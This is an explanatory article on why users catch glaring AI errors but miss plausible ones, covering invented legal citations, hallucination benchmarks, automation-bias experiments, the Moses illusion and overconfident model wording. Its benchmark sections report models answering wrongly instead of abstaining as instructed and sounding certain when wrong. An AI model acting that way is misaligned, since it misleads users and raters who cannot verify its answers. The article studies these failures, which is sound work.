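# Glaring and plausible AI errors: what users notice, what they miss, and what their feedback can teach a model

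## What makes an AI error glaring or plausible?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, summarise documents, write code and draft professional texts. Each runs on a language model, an artificial intelligence (AI) system that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Some of that text is false. Users recognise some false answers immediately but accept others that have the form and tone of a true answer. Psychologists, engineers and AI developers study this difference because people decide how far to trust a system partly from the mistakes they notice, and because developers use people's reactions to judge and train their models.

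A *glaring error* is a wrong output that a given user recognises as wrong on reading it, without looking anything up. A *plausible error* is a wrong output that a given user cannot tell from a correct one without checking it. The category depends on the user, so the same sentence can be a glaring error for one person and a plausible error for another.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of what language models know, includes a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million British thermal units per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8, and the paper gives 28.0 as an example of a wrong one. Hardly anyone outside the fuel and steel trades could object to 28.0, though an engineer who works with the figure every week might object at once. If the model had answered "forty kilometres", everybody would have seen the mistake, because a distance can't be a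 heating value. Readers notice an error when it contradicts the question, another part of the answer or a fact they already know.

Whether an error is glaring or plausible also depends on how much effort it takes to check. Strictly, checking comes after reading, but a check that takes little effort can happen during reading. Most people can add three prices in their heads almost without noticing, so a wrong total stands out. With forty prices they need a calculator, and the same kind of mistake becomes plausible. Effort also affects how long a plausible error goes undetected. A reader with a reference table can find the wrong figure for coke in a minute or so, whereas refuting a false statement about the long-term effects of a drug might take days of reading. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* points out that double-checking can use up the hours that the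 tool saved.

Some errors are omissions, which leave nothing on the page to notice. Axios describes a study at the Yale School of Medicine in which first-year students revised their own clinical notes using AI-generated drafts. The AI drafts often omitted important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted. The student who examined the patient might spot the gap, but a doctor who has only the note sees a tidy record in which every statement may be true.

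### An invented court citation

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions in a fixed form: the names of the parties, the volume and page of the series that printed the decision, the court and the year. A language model trained on many thousands of these citations can produce a new one, in perfect form, for a case that never took place. The citation looks normal to the lawyer who asked for it and to the client. A specialist who knows the leading decisions on the point may wonder why she has never heard of this one. Everyone else has to look the case up in a legal database, but a single search is enough to check it.

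Lawyers keep skipping the check, even though it takes little effort. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned an attorney in April 2026 over briefs full of inaccurate AI-generated citations. After learning that one filing cited a made-up precedent, he promised that it would not happen again and then, a justice wrote, cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence". Damien Charlotin, a research fellow at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of more than 1,400 cases from the past three years in which courts have dealt with AI errors. He put the recent rate at around 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. The database omits fictitious cases that neither the judge nor the other side looked up, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

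An error's visibility is separate from its severity, meaning how much harm it does. If a chatbot says that a week has eight days, the user will notice the error and ignore it, but invented citations and other unchecked AI text have led to dismissed appeals, fines for attorneys and fired journalists, according to Scientific American. Glaring errors can also be severe. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, may delete the wrong folder, which the user sees immediately but may be unable to undo. A plausible mistake in the date of a minor battle, however, may never hurt anyone. Still, a glaring error in a written answer can do only limited damage because a reader who sees it before acting can discard the answer, a safeguard that plausible errors lack.

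How visible an error is depends on how hard it is to recognise a wrong result, which can differ greatly from how hard it is to produce a right one. The two are easy to confuse. Most people cannot draw a realistic human hand, yet a small child notices a sixth finger. Any literate adult can count the letter "e" in a paragraph, but if a model reports 41 and the true number is 43, the reader finds out only by counting. Someone who does count may find the miscount absurd, but until then it was a plausible error, and sorting AI mistakes into "silly" and "serious" would have misclassified it.

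### Catch rate and false alarms

Researchers can measure how well people spot errors by showing them a mix of right and wrong answers and asking them to judge each one. Each judgment has one of four outcomes, because the answer can be right or wrong and the person can judge it right or wrong.

| | The person judges the answer wrong | The person judges the answer right |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is wrong** | Caught error | Missed error |
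| **The answer is right** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong answers that a person judges to be wrong. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct answers that the person judges to be wrong.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, and 20 are wrong. A reader who rejects every answer catches all 20 errors, but she also rejects the 80 correct answers. Because she gives every answer the same verdict, her verdicts don't help anyone identify the wrong ones. A reader who accepts every answer raises no false alarms but catches no errors, and his verdicts are equally unhelpful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

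Another reader might reject 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones. His catch rate is 60% and his false-alarm rate is 10%, and the gap of 50 percentage points is a simple measure of how well he discriminates. For the reader who doubts everything, the gap is zero. A catch rate reported without the false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret. A warning that makes people more suspicious of every answer will raise the catch rate even if they get no better at telling wrong answers from right ones.

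The proportion of wrong answers also matters. Suppose the chatbot improves until only 5 answers in 100 are wrong, and the same reader still catches the same share of errors and rejects the same share of correct answers. He will catch 3 errors and reject 9 or 10 correct answers, so about three-quarters of his objections will be mistaken, up from two-fifths when 20 answers in 100 were wrong. A better model can therefore make a reader's doubts less likely to be right, even if the remaining errors are no more convincing.

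### Trust, reliance and feedback

Nobody checks every answer, and trust helps determine which ones people check. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 research review, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguish this attitude from *reliance*, which is a behaviour. With a chatbot, reliance means acting on its output. A person can trust a system without relying on it, for instance when there is no time to switch it on or when using it takes more effort than it saves.

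*Over-reliance* is acting on wrong outputs, and *under-reliance* is rejecting right ones. The older literature on automation calls the corresponding failures misuse and disuse, and Lee and See give examples of both. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 failed to take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automatic navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of their benefit.

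*Trust calibration* is the match between how reliable a person believes a system to be and how reliable it is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Good calibration on average does not make a person good at catching errors. A user may correctly believe that a chatbot is right nine times in ten without knowing which answers are wrong. This user partly lacks what Lee and See call *specificity*, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function of the system, or to a particular moment, rather than to the whole. Somebody with high specificity might accept a chatbot's grammar without checking it but check every citation.

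Algorithm aversion and automation bias are two common failures of reliance. *Algorithm aversion*, which Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues demonstrated in a series of experiments, means avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err, even where it outperforms the alternative. *Automation bias* means following a machine's advice instead of checking or judging for oneself, and the grounding of the *Royal Majesty* is a good example. Algorithm aversion can begin only after a user notices an error, and automation bias makes users less likely to notice one.

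The wording of an answer also affects trust. *Fluency* is the ease with which people read and understand a text, and readers tend to take it as a sign of truth. Language models write fluently whether or not the content is correct. *Ground-truth feedback*, which means learning whether an answer was correct after judging it, could help users correct a false impression. Lawyers sometimes get this feedback from a judge, but most users rarely get it. Sophie Nightingale, a psychologist at Lancaster University, told Scientific American that people who see no reason to question the tool "don't ever get to the ground truth".

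Users also give developers information through *user feedback*, which includes ratings, preferences between two answers, complaints, corrections and other reactions. Developers can use it as evidence of how well a model behaves, and they can train on it. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Usually, people rate or compare a sample of outputs, and developers build a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those ratings. They then use its predictions to train the first model, so people don't have to rate every output. Human raters can mark down only the errors they notice, so the difference between glaring and plausible errors affects this kind of training.

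### Errors in late 2026

The leading models now make fewer factual mistakes than their predecessors. Developers call a false statement that a model presents as fact a *hallucination*, and OpenAI has an internal test for it. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Within hours, OpenAI changed the figures to 2% and 9.4%, then changed them back. Two Stanford researchers complained that the accompanying documentation did not give the number of test items. The exact rates therefore deserve little weight, but the newer model has a much lower rate in both versions.

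How a model responds when it lacks the correct answer is a different question, and AA-Omniscience, the test that contains the coal-coke question, addresses it. Jackson and colleagues built the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering, and made them hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. The models work from memory, without a search engine or other tools. Their instructions are to answer only if confident, and to abstain sooner than give a wrong answer. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the hallucination rate follows from the counts:

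hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it could not answer correctly, and a partial answer or none to the other half. It does not mean that half of all the model's answers are wrong.

Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking firm that runs the test, now uses a revised set of 3,000 questions. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reports rates on this set of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% each for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

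The table uses each model's accuracy, the share of all questions it answers correctly, to convert these rates into wrong answers per hundred questions for four models. The results are from Jackson and colleagues (2025), Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (September 2026) and the October results for Gemini 4 Carbon. The numbers are rounded.

| Model and date of result | Question set | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
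|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, November 2025 | Before revision | 39 | 49 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Before revision | 63 | 19 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Before revision | 50 | 8 | 42 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, October 2026 | After revision | 58 | 5 | 37 |

GPT-6 Astra gave well under half as many wrong answers as GPT-5 had given ten months earlier. But when it could not get a question right, it still gave a wrong answer about half the time, despite being instructed to abstain. Gemini 4 Argon answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-6 Astra, but it also misled far less often because it declined so many. The two models have almost the same overall score on the benchmark, 42 and 43, which is calculated by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones. A user who cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one might well prefer Argon.

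The rate can rise while the number of errors falls. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 50% gives 20 wrong answers, while one that answers 70 correctly and has a rate of 60% gives 18. The rate also depends on which questions are in the test. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains that the revision removed questions that had become too easy to separate the models. Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4% between the two sets, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed, from 51% to 50%.

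Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that models answer when they could abstain because of how the field scores them. Most tests give credit for a correct answer and deduct nothing for a wrong one, so a model that attempts every question scores higher than one that sometimes declines. This gives laboratories a reason to train models to attempt every question.

A test of expert knowledge without a search engine probably overstates how often a chatbot misleads people in everyday use. It is better evidence of what the remaining mistakes look like. The answers are names, dates or numbers, so a wrong one can easily have the right form and a believable size, like the 28.0 for coal coke. Few readers outside the field would notice the error.

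## How often do people catch wrong AI answers?

When an AI gives people a wrong answer in an experiment, they usually accept it. In the experiments that allow a direct count, people caught between about 20% and 42% of the errors. Direct counts are rare. Most researchers instead measure how many questions people get right with good advice, with bad advice and, in the better designs, with no advice. A drop in accuracy under bad advice shows that people accepted some of the errors, but not exactly how many.

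### Reasoning puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report the most complete figures. In three experiments, 1,372 people tried puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once and a right answer that takes some thought. In the best-known item from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

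Participants could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short justification.

The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people. The 121 who had no chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The other 238, who could use a chatbot, solved 71.0% of the puzzles it got right and 31.5% of those it got wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles.

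The table gives the results of all three experiments as catch rates and false-alarm rates. It covers only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, and an answer they rejected counts as one they judged wrong.

| Condition | Catch rate (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 20.2 | 7.3 | 12.9 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 25.4 | 19.7 | 5.7 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 27.7 | 32.6 | −4.9 |
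| Experiment 3, no bonus or feedback | 20.0 | 12.4 | 7.6 |
| Experiment 3, bonus and feedback | 42.3 | 7.8 | 34.5 |

With 30 seconds per puzzle, people rejected right answers slightly more often than wrong ones. The difference from the untimed group could be chance, and some people may have run out of time. Participants in the bottom row earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and they learned immediately whether they had been right. They caught twice as many errors as the comparison group and rejected fewer right answers, so they were better at telling right from wrong, not just more doubtful. Shaw and Nave introduced the bonus and the feedback together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

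Even the group with the bonus and feedback did worse with bad advice than with none. Everyone in the third experiment attempted one puzzle without the chatbot, and 64.2% of this group got it right. On puzzles where the chatbot gave a wrong answer, the same group got 45.5% right.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77% with it and 65% without it, even though half its answers were wrong. People who received more wrong answers were not detectably less confident than those who received fewer.

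Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using it to support their own reasoning. The label goes somewhat beyond the data, which record people's answers but not how hard they thought. The planted errors were also the mistakes that people tend to make unaided, so someone who had already settled on ten cents and then got the same answer from the chatbot would count as having followed bad advice. The 80% who accepted wrong answers in the first experiment therefore include people who were already wrong and whom the chatbot failed to correct. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, though this average also includes puzzles that people answered without opening the chat.

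### Saying "I don't know"

When someone doubts an AI's answer but has no better one, the sensible response is to give no answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do this when an AI is available. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Few of these details are described online, so a language model is likely to make up an answer. The researchers used StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash because it almost always got these questions wrong.

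In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the model declined 6%. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments put money at stake for only some participants, who earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question, much as an AI summary appears above search results. The table gives that experiment's results as percentages of all answers. Subtracting the other two percentages from 100 gives the share of wrong answers.

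| | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 27 | 35 | 38 |
| AI answer shown, no money at stake | 7 | 1 | 92 |
| No AI, money at stake | 27 | 39 | 34 |
| AI answer shown, money at stake | 14 | 7 | 79 |

Under the payment rule, the average person who saw the AI's answers stood to lose about 39 cents over six questions, compared with about 4 cents for someone who saw none. Payment made people somewhat more careful. In the two experiments where they could choose whether to ask the AI, those with money at stake asked it less often (4.9 versus 5.4 times out of six in one, and 4.5 versus 5.3 in the other) and gave more right answers. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. Contrary to Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction, AI did not weaken the effect of payment on declining to answer.

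One experiment measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, average confidence was 30 without AI and 76 with AI, while the share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%. With money at stake, average confidence rose from 38 to 74 with AI, and the share of right answers fell from 33% to 17%.

These results don't show how often people caught the AI's wrong answers, because someone who rejected the AI's answer and then guessed badly was marked wrong, just like someone who copied it. The fall in accuracy also overstates how much knowledge people gave up, because the scoring was generous. Green, brown and blue all counted as right for the turtle, so someone who had never seen the film could score by guessing that turtles are green. Some of the right answers that disappeared when the AI was available were probably lucky guesses. The drop in "I don't know" answers is more reliable,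 since it doesn't depend on which answers counted as right.

### Physicians and radiologists

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that tested experts in their own field. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions, and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional diagnostic resources. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

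About 70% of participants in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the group with error-free advice and 76.1% in the group with flawed advice.

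The trial shows that physicians with this training let serious errors through, but it cannot show whether they would have done better without AI, because no group worked without it. Flawed advice may have caused these gaps by leading physicians away from diagnoses they would have reached alone, or only by depriving them of help that the other group received. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so an average over all six would understate the effect in those three.

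Physicians don't simply copy what a model writes, either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians either never obtained its good answers or didn't use them.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared 27 radiologists with different levels of experience. The radiologists graded breast X-rays on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how strongly an image suggests cancer. Each image came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system but the researchers had actually chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

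| Experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right (%) | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists graded more than twice as many images correctly as the least experienced, as one would expect if more of the errors were glaring to them. But even the most experienced got more than half of those images wrong. This experiment also had no condition without AI, so we can't tell how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have misread anyway. The first ten suggestions were correct, which probably encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest.

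In medical imaging, an AI can also err by failing to flag a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also spent less time looking at the cancers, so the lack of a flag seems to have made them search less.

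### From the laboratory to everyday use

The AIs in these experiments were wrong far more often than people would tolerate in a product. Step 3.5 Flash was wrong almost every time, GPT-4o was wrong half the time by design, and the radiologists received wrong suggestions for 12 of 40 images. Newer models are also better at the film questions. Marcoccia and colleagues tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and all three failed on the hardest of the six questions but were often right on the others.

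High error rates exaggerate the total cost of trusting an AI. Suppose that the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's first experiment had been right in a proportion *p* of cases instead of half, and that people had consulted and followed it exactly as they did. The percentage of puzzles they solved would be:

accuracy = 71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*)

People with access to the chatbot would solve more than the unaided 45.8% of puzzles once it was right more than about 36% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, they would solve 69%, while still missing four out of five of its errors when they consulted it. Following a good model's advice is a sensible habit for most users, and the experimenters created conditions in which it fails.

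Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) point out in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that studies in which people and AI do well together usually involve AIs with low error rates. These studies therefore provide little evidence of how people would handle an AI that errs more often.

People may catch a smaller share of AI errors outside the laboratory, because someone who meets an error in one of every fifty answers has fewer chances to become suspicious than someone who meets one in every second answer. Experiments with repeated advice test how far such suspicion develops. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

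Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help. That is the right design for finding out what people can detect from the answer and their own reasoning, but it underestimates what a user with a search engine could catch. Even so, errors got past the Pakistani physicians, who had reference material, and the lawyers who filed invented citations, who had far more than ten cents at stake and access to a legal database.

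Both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department (DBMI). People will therefore tend to catch a smaller share of wrong answers in experiments that show the AI's answer from the start than in those that ask for their own answer first.

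The effect of planting errors is harder to predict. An error that a researcher inserts into an otherwise sound recommendation may clash with the surrounding text, which would make it easier to spot than a natural error. It will be harder to spot if the researcher picks the most tempting mistake, as Shaw and Nave did.

### Does visibility explain the misses?

Nearly all the wrong answers in these experiments were believable. In the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, for example, Monica drives a blue Toyota Aygo, but Step 3.5 Flash answered a 2007 Fiat 500, Claude Sonnet 4.6 a Toyota Auris and GPT-5.5 a scooter. Without glaring errors for comparison, a low catch rate can't show how much plausibility contributed to people missing the errors. They might have missed glaring errors too, since researchers at Penn State have found that people may accept even absurd claims from a conversational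 chatbot.

The third experiment by Shaw and Nave gives one reason to doubt that people miss errors only because they look plausible. Both groups saw the same puzzles and planted errors, but the catch rate rose from 20% to 42% with the bonus and feedback. Some people evidently could detect the errors but didn't make the effort without that encouragement. For example, ten cents is a plausible wrong answer for the price of the ball, but anyone can check it by adding the prices of the bat and ball.

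Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, varied how hard the errors were to recognise. They showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions from several subjects and three levels of difficulty, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. A language model wrote all the explanations, including persuasive defences of the wrong answers. Participants rated how much they trusted each one, from 1 to 7.

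On easy questions, wrong answers averaged 3.69 and right answers 4.98. On hard questions, wrong answers averaged 4.73, about 0.2 points higher than right ones. People could tell the difference only where they were likely to know the material. This is the best evidence among these studies that an error's visibility affects whether people doubt it.

Participants trusted wrong answers more than right ones in medicine and biology (5.10 against 4.76) and in business, but trusted them much less than right ones in mathematics, law and history. Fan and colleagues suggest that people scrutinise answers better in subjects that depend on logic or interpretation than in those that depend on facts. History fits that explanation poorly because it also depends heavily on facts. Participants may have done better in history because more of them remember it from school.

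Participants also gave a reason for each rating. In about 65% of cases, they said they had relied on the explanation, and in those cases they trusted wrong and right answers almost equally, with average ratings of 4.53 and 4.59. When they said they had relied on what they already knew, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76. Knowledge helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, but mainly by raising their trust in right answers, with little effect on their trust in wrong ones.

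Participants rated how much they trusted each answer rather than judging it right or wrong, so the experiment provides no catch rates. Even on easy questions, the average rating for wrong answers was close to the middle of the scale, which suggests that many participants were unsure and did not reject them outright. The easy and hard questions may also have differed in ways other than difficulty. Before the experiment, the researchers removed the explanations that seemed least trustworthy. This would have removed some of the most glaring errors, so the visibility of an error probably matters more than the results suggest.

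Reports from ordinary use fit the idea that visibility matters, but they have their own bias. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) surveyed 63 computer engineering students about the hallucinations they had encountered and how they had identified them. Slightly more than half of the usable comments on identification described a direct judgement, most often that an answer was illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. One student wrote, "when it talks nonsense". The other 46% of comments described some kind of check, such as consulting lecture notes, running the code or asking the model again.

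Some of the signs students relied on were that an answer was too long, too general or too detailed. Many correct answers have these traits too, so relying on them would also produce false alarms. The survey did not measure how often the students' suspicions were right.

The students most often recalled wrong or non-existent sources, which made up almost a quarter of their comments about specific problems. Invented sources may not be the most common error, though, because students could report only the errors they noticed. A student who tries to open a paper that doesn't exist finds out immediately, and a student who runs faulty code on a circuit board sees that it doesn't work. The survey could not capture a slightly wrong explanation of an algorithm that nobody looked up or tested.

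## Why do wrong answers that sound right escape notice?

People often miss an error because they don't know the subject well enough to recognise it, but they also miss errors that contradict things they know. Psychologists were studying such lapses with trick questions decades before chatbots existed. The best known is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", although most of them know that in the Bible Noah took the animals.

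### The Moses illusion

Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this effect, the *Moses illusion*, in 1981. They warned participants that some questions might be distorted and have no answer. Participants still gave the usual answer to 52.3% of the distorted questions, even though they knew enough to spot the errors. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reviews these experiments and later ones.

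In a second experiment, Erickson and Mattson turned the question into a statement, "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked whether it was true or false. This time people missed the wrong name 26.5% of the time. The statement puts the name first, where it attracts more attention. People also have to judge the whole sentence to decide whether it is true, whereas the original question only requires a number. Either change could explain the improvement. If the task matters, people probably catch fewer errors in everyday use than in experiments where they judge each answer, because chatbot users usually want information and aren't checking the answer for mistakes.

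Erickson and Mattson also tried other names, including Adam, Abraham and Nixon. The more closely a name was related to Noah's, the more people missed the mistake, and with Nixon the illusion disappeared. Later researchers found that similar sounds also strengthen the illusion, and Moses and Noah have the same number of syllables and the same first vowel.

The usual explanation is *partial matching*, which Reder and Cleeremans proposed. A reader compares a sentence with what she remembers and stops as soon as enough of it fits. Animals, pairs and the Ark all fit the story of the flood, and Moses fits well enough because he is another Old Testament patriarch with a story about water. Nixon doesn't fit at all, so the reader notices the error.

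People seem to miss that Moses is the wrong name, rather than notice it and politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant to ask. Reder and Kusbit told some participants to answer literally and others to ignore small inconsistencies. If people noticed the wrong names, ignoring them would take an extra step, so the second task should be harder. Participants' errors and response times suggested that it was easier.

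Speckmann and Unkelbach tested the politeness explanation differently, by offering "This question can't be answered in this form" as one of four possible answers. They gave 200 Americans 40 trivia questions, half of them distorted, and afterwards asked for each correct name (for example, which biblical figure took the animals on the Ark). Participants knew 73% of the names. They gave the usual answer to 54% of the distorted questions and to 52% of those for which they knew the correct name, so ignorance explains very little of the illusion.

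Lack of motivation doesn't explain much of it either. In their third experiment, with 315 students in Germany, Speckmann and Unkelbach paid some participants for each correct answer and deducted the same amount for each incorrect one. At the higher rate, a student could earn up to €12 on top of a flat payment of €4. The table shows their results as percentages. Catching an error means saying that a distorted question has no answer, and a false alarm means saying this about an undistorted question.

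| Gain or loss per answer | Gave the usual answer to distorted questions (%) | Catch rate (%) | False-alarm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 40 | 11 |
| 15 cents | 45 | 43 | 11 |
| 30 cents | 40 | 45 | 11 |

The higher payment reduced the illusion by about a sixth. Of the students it helped, some recognised the distortion and others only switched to "don't know". The total number of correct answers didn't rise reliably. This experiment used the wording "can't say", which some students may have taken to mean "I don't know", so the researchers repeated the experiment with clearer wording. Across the two experiments, they again concluded that money had only a small effect.

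Shaw and Nave, by contrast, doubled the catch rate in their reasoning puzzles with a bonus and immediate feedback. Since money alone did so little to reduce the Moses illusion, the feedback may explain much of the improvement. But the tasks also differ, because people with a reason to be careful can redo the sum for the price of the ball, while someone who has read Moses and thought of Noah doesn't know that there is anything to recheck.

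A chatbot's answer can contain the same kind of slip. Suppose someone asks how long the first Moon walk lasted, and the chatbot replies that Armstrong and Collins spent about two and a half hours outside. Many readers know that Buzz Aldrin walked on the Moon with Armstrong while Michael Collins stayed in orbit, but they may miss the error because the question was about the duration, which is right. They would notice "Armstrong and Einstein" at once. A language model is much more likely to write Collins than Einstein, so its slips tend to be the kind that readers miss through partial matching.

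Expertise offers some protection. Cantor and Marsh found that experts fell for the illusion less often, and similarly, the most experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions about breast X-rays. Knowing a fact well seems to help more than just being able to recall it when asked.

### Fluent writing

Song and Schwarz found that the Moses illusion also weakens when a question is harder to process, possibly because difficulty makes readers more critical. Lee, Kim and Schwarz got a similar result with a fishy smell, which English speakers associate with suspicion. Each may prompt readers to look more closely, though neither identifies the wrong word. Readers get no such prompt from a language model's fluent prose.

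In 2026, communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands tested how fluency affects people's ratings of chatbot answers. Readers who had passed a quiz on the subject were shown answers that were either fluent or curt, and either correct or hallucinated. They rated a fluent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

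That tie suggests that readers marked the fluent chatbot down for some of its mistakes, and that its good writing made up for them. If fluency raises ratings and readers had noticed none of the errors, the fluent but wrong chatbot should have scored higher than the curt but correct one. A rating combines the two effects, so it can't show how many errors each reader caught.

People may also find it hard to judge correctness separately from style, even when asked to. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators assessed answers from several language models in three rounds, using separate criteria such as correctness, relevance, consistency and groundedness (whether the evidence supports an answer). The evaluators often confused these criteria. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong but well-formed answers as credible.

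This pattern is believable because checking dense material is tiring. But the researchers changed both the tasks and the assessment forms between rounds, so it is hard to say how much of the shift the density caused. The evaluators may also have been getting tired of the exercise.

### Confident wording and long explanations

How confident people sound often helps you judge whether they are right. A colleague who says "I'm certain" has usually checked, and if she says "I think", she is warning you that she may be wrong. Her confidence is informative only if she is right more often when she sounds sure.

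In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested whether it works for language models. They gave three models from 2024 about 7,500 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages (English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin) and prompted them to express certainty or uncertainty in every answer. Human annotators then graded each of GPT-4o's expressions as weak, moderate or strong ("I am 100% sure it is" counts as strong).

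Across the five languages, about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. The rate was lowest in English, at 11%, and highest in Mandarin, at 18%. GPT-4o got about 19% of all the English questions wrong, so strong wording was some evidence that an answer was right, but far weaker evidence than the words imply. Meta's two Llama models were not noticeably more accurate when they sounded sure. The larger one was wrong in 39% of its strongly worded answers and the smaller one in 49%.

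Rathi and colleagues then tested how people respond to these expressions. They showed bilingual speakers difficult geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, with only the opening words of an AI's reply ("I think it's..."). Participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. Since they never saw the AI's answer, only the wording could affect their choice. They relied heavily on strongly worded replies in every language.

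Hedging reduced reliance, though not equally in every language. GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions were weak, but the same bilingual participants were more likely to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than on its English translation. Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so "I think" is a weaker warning in Japanese. The extra hedging and the readers' tendency to discount it roughly cancelled out.

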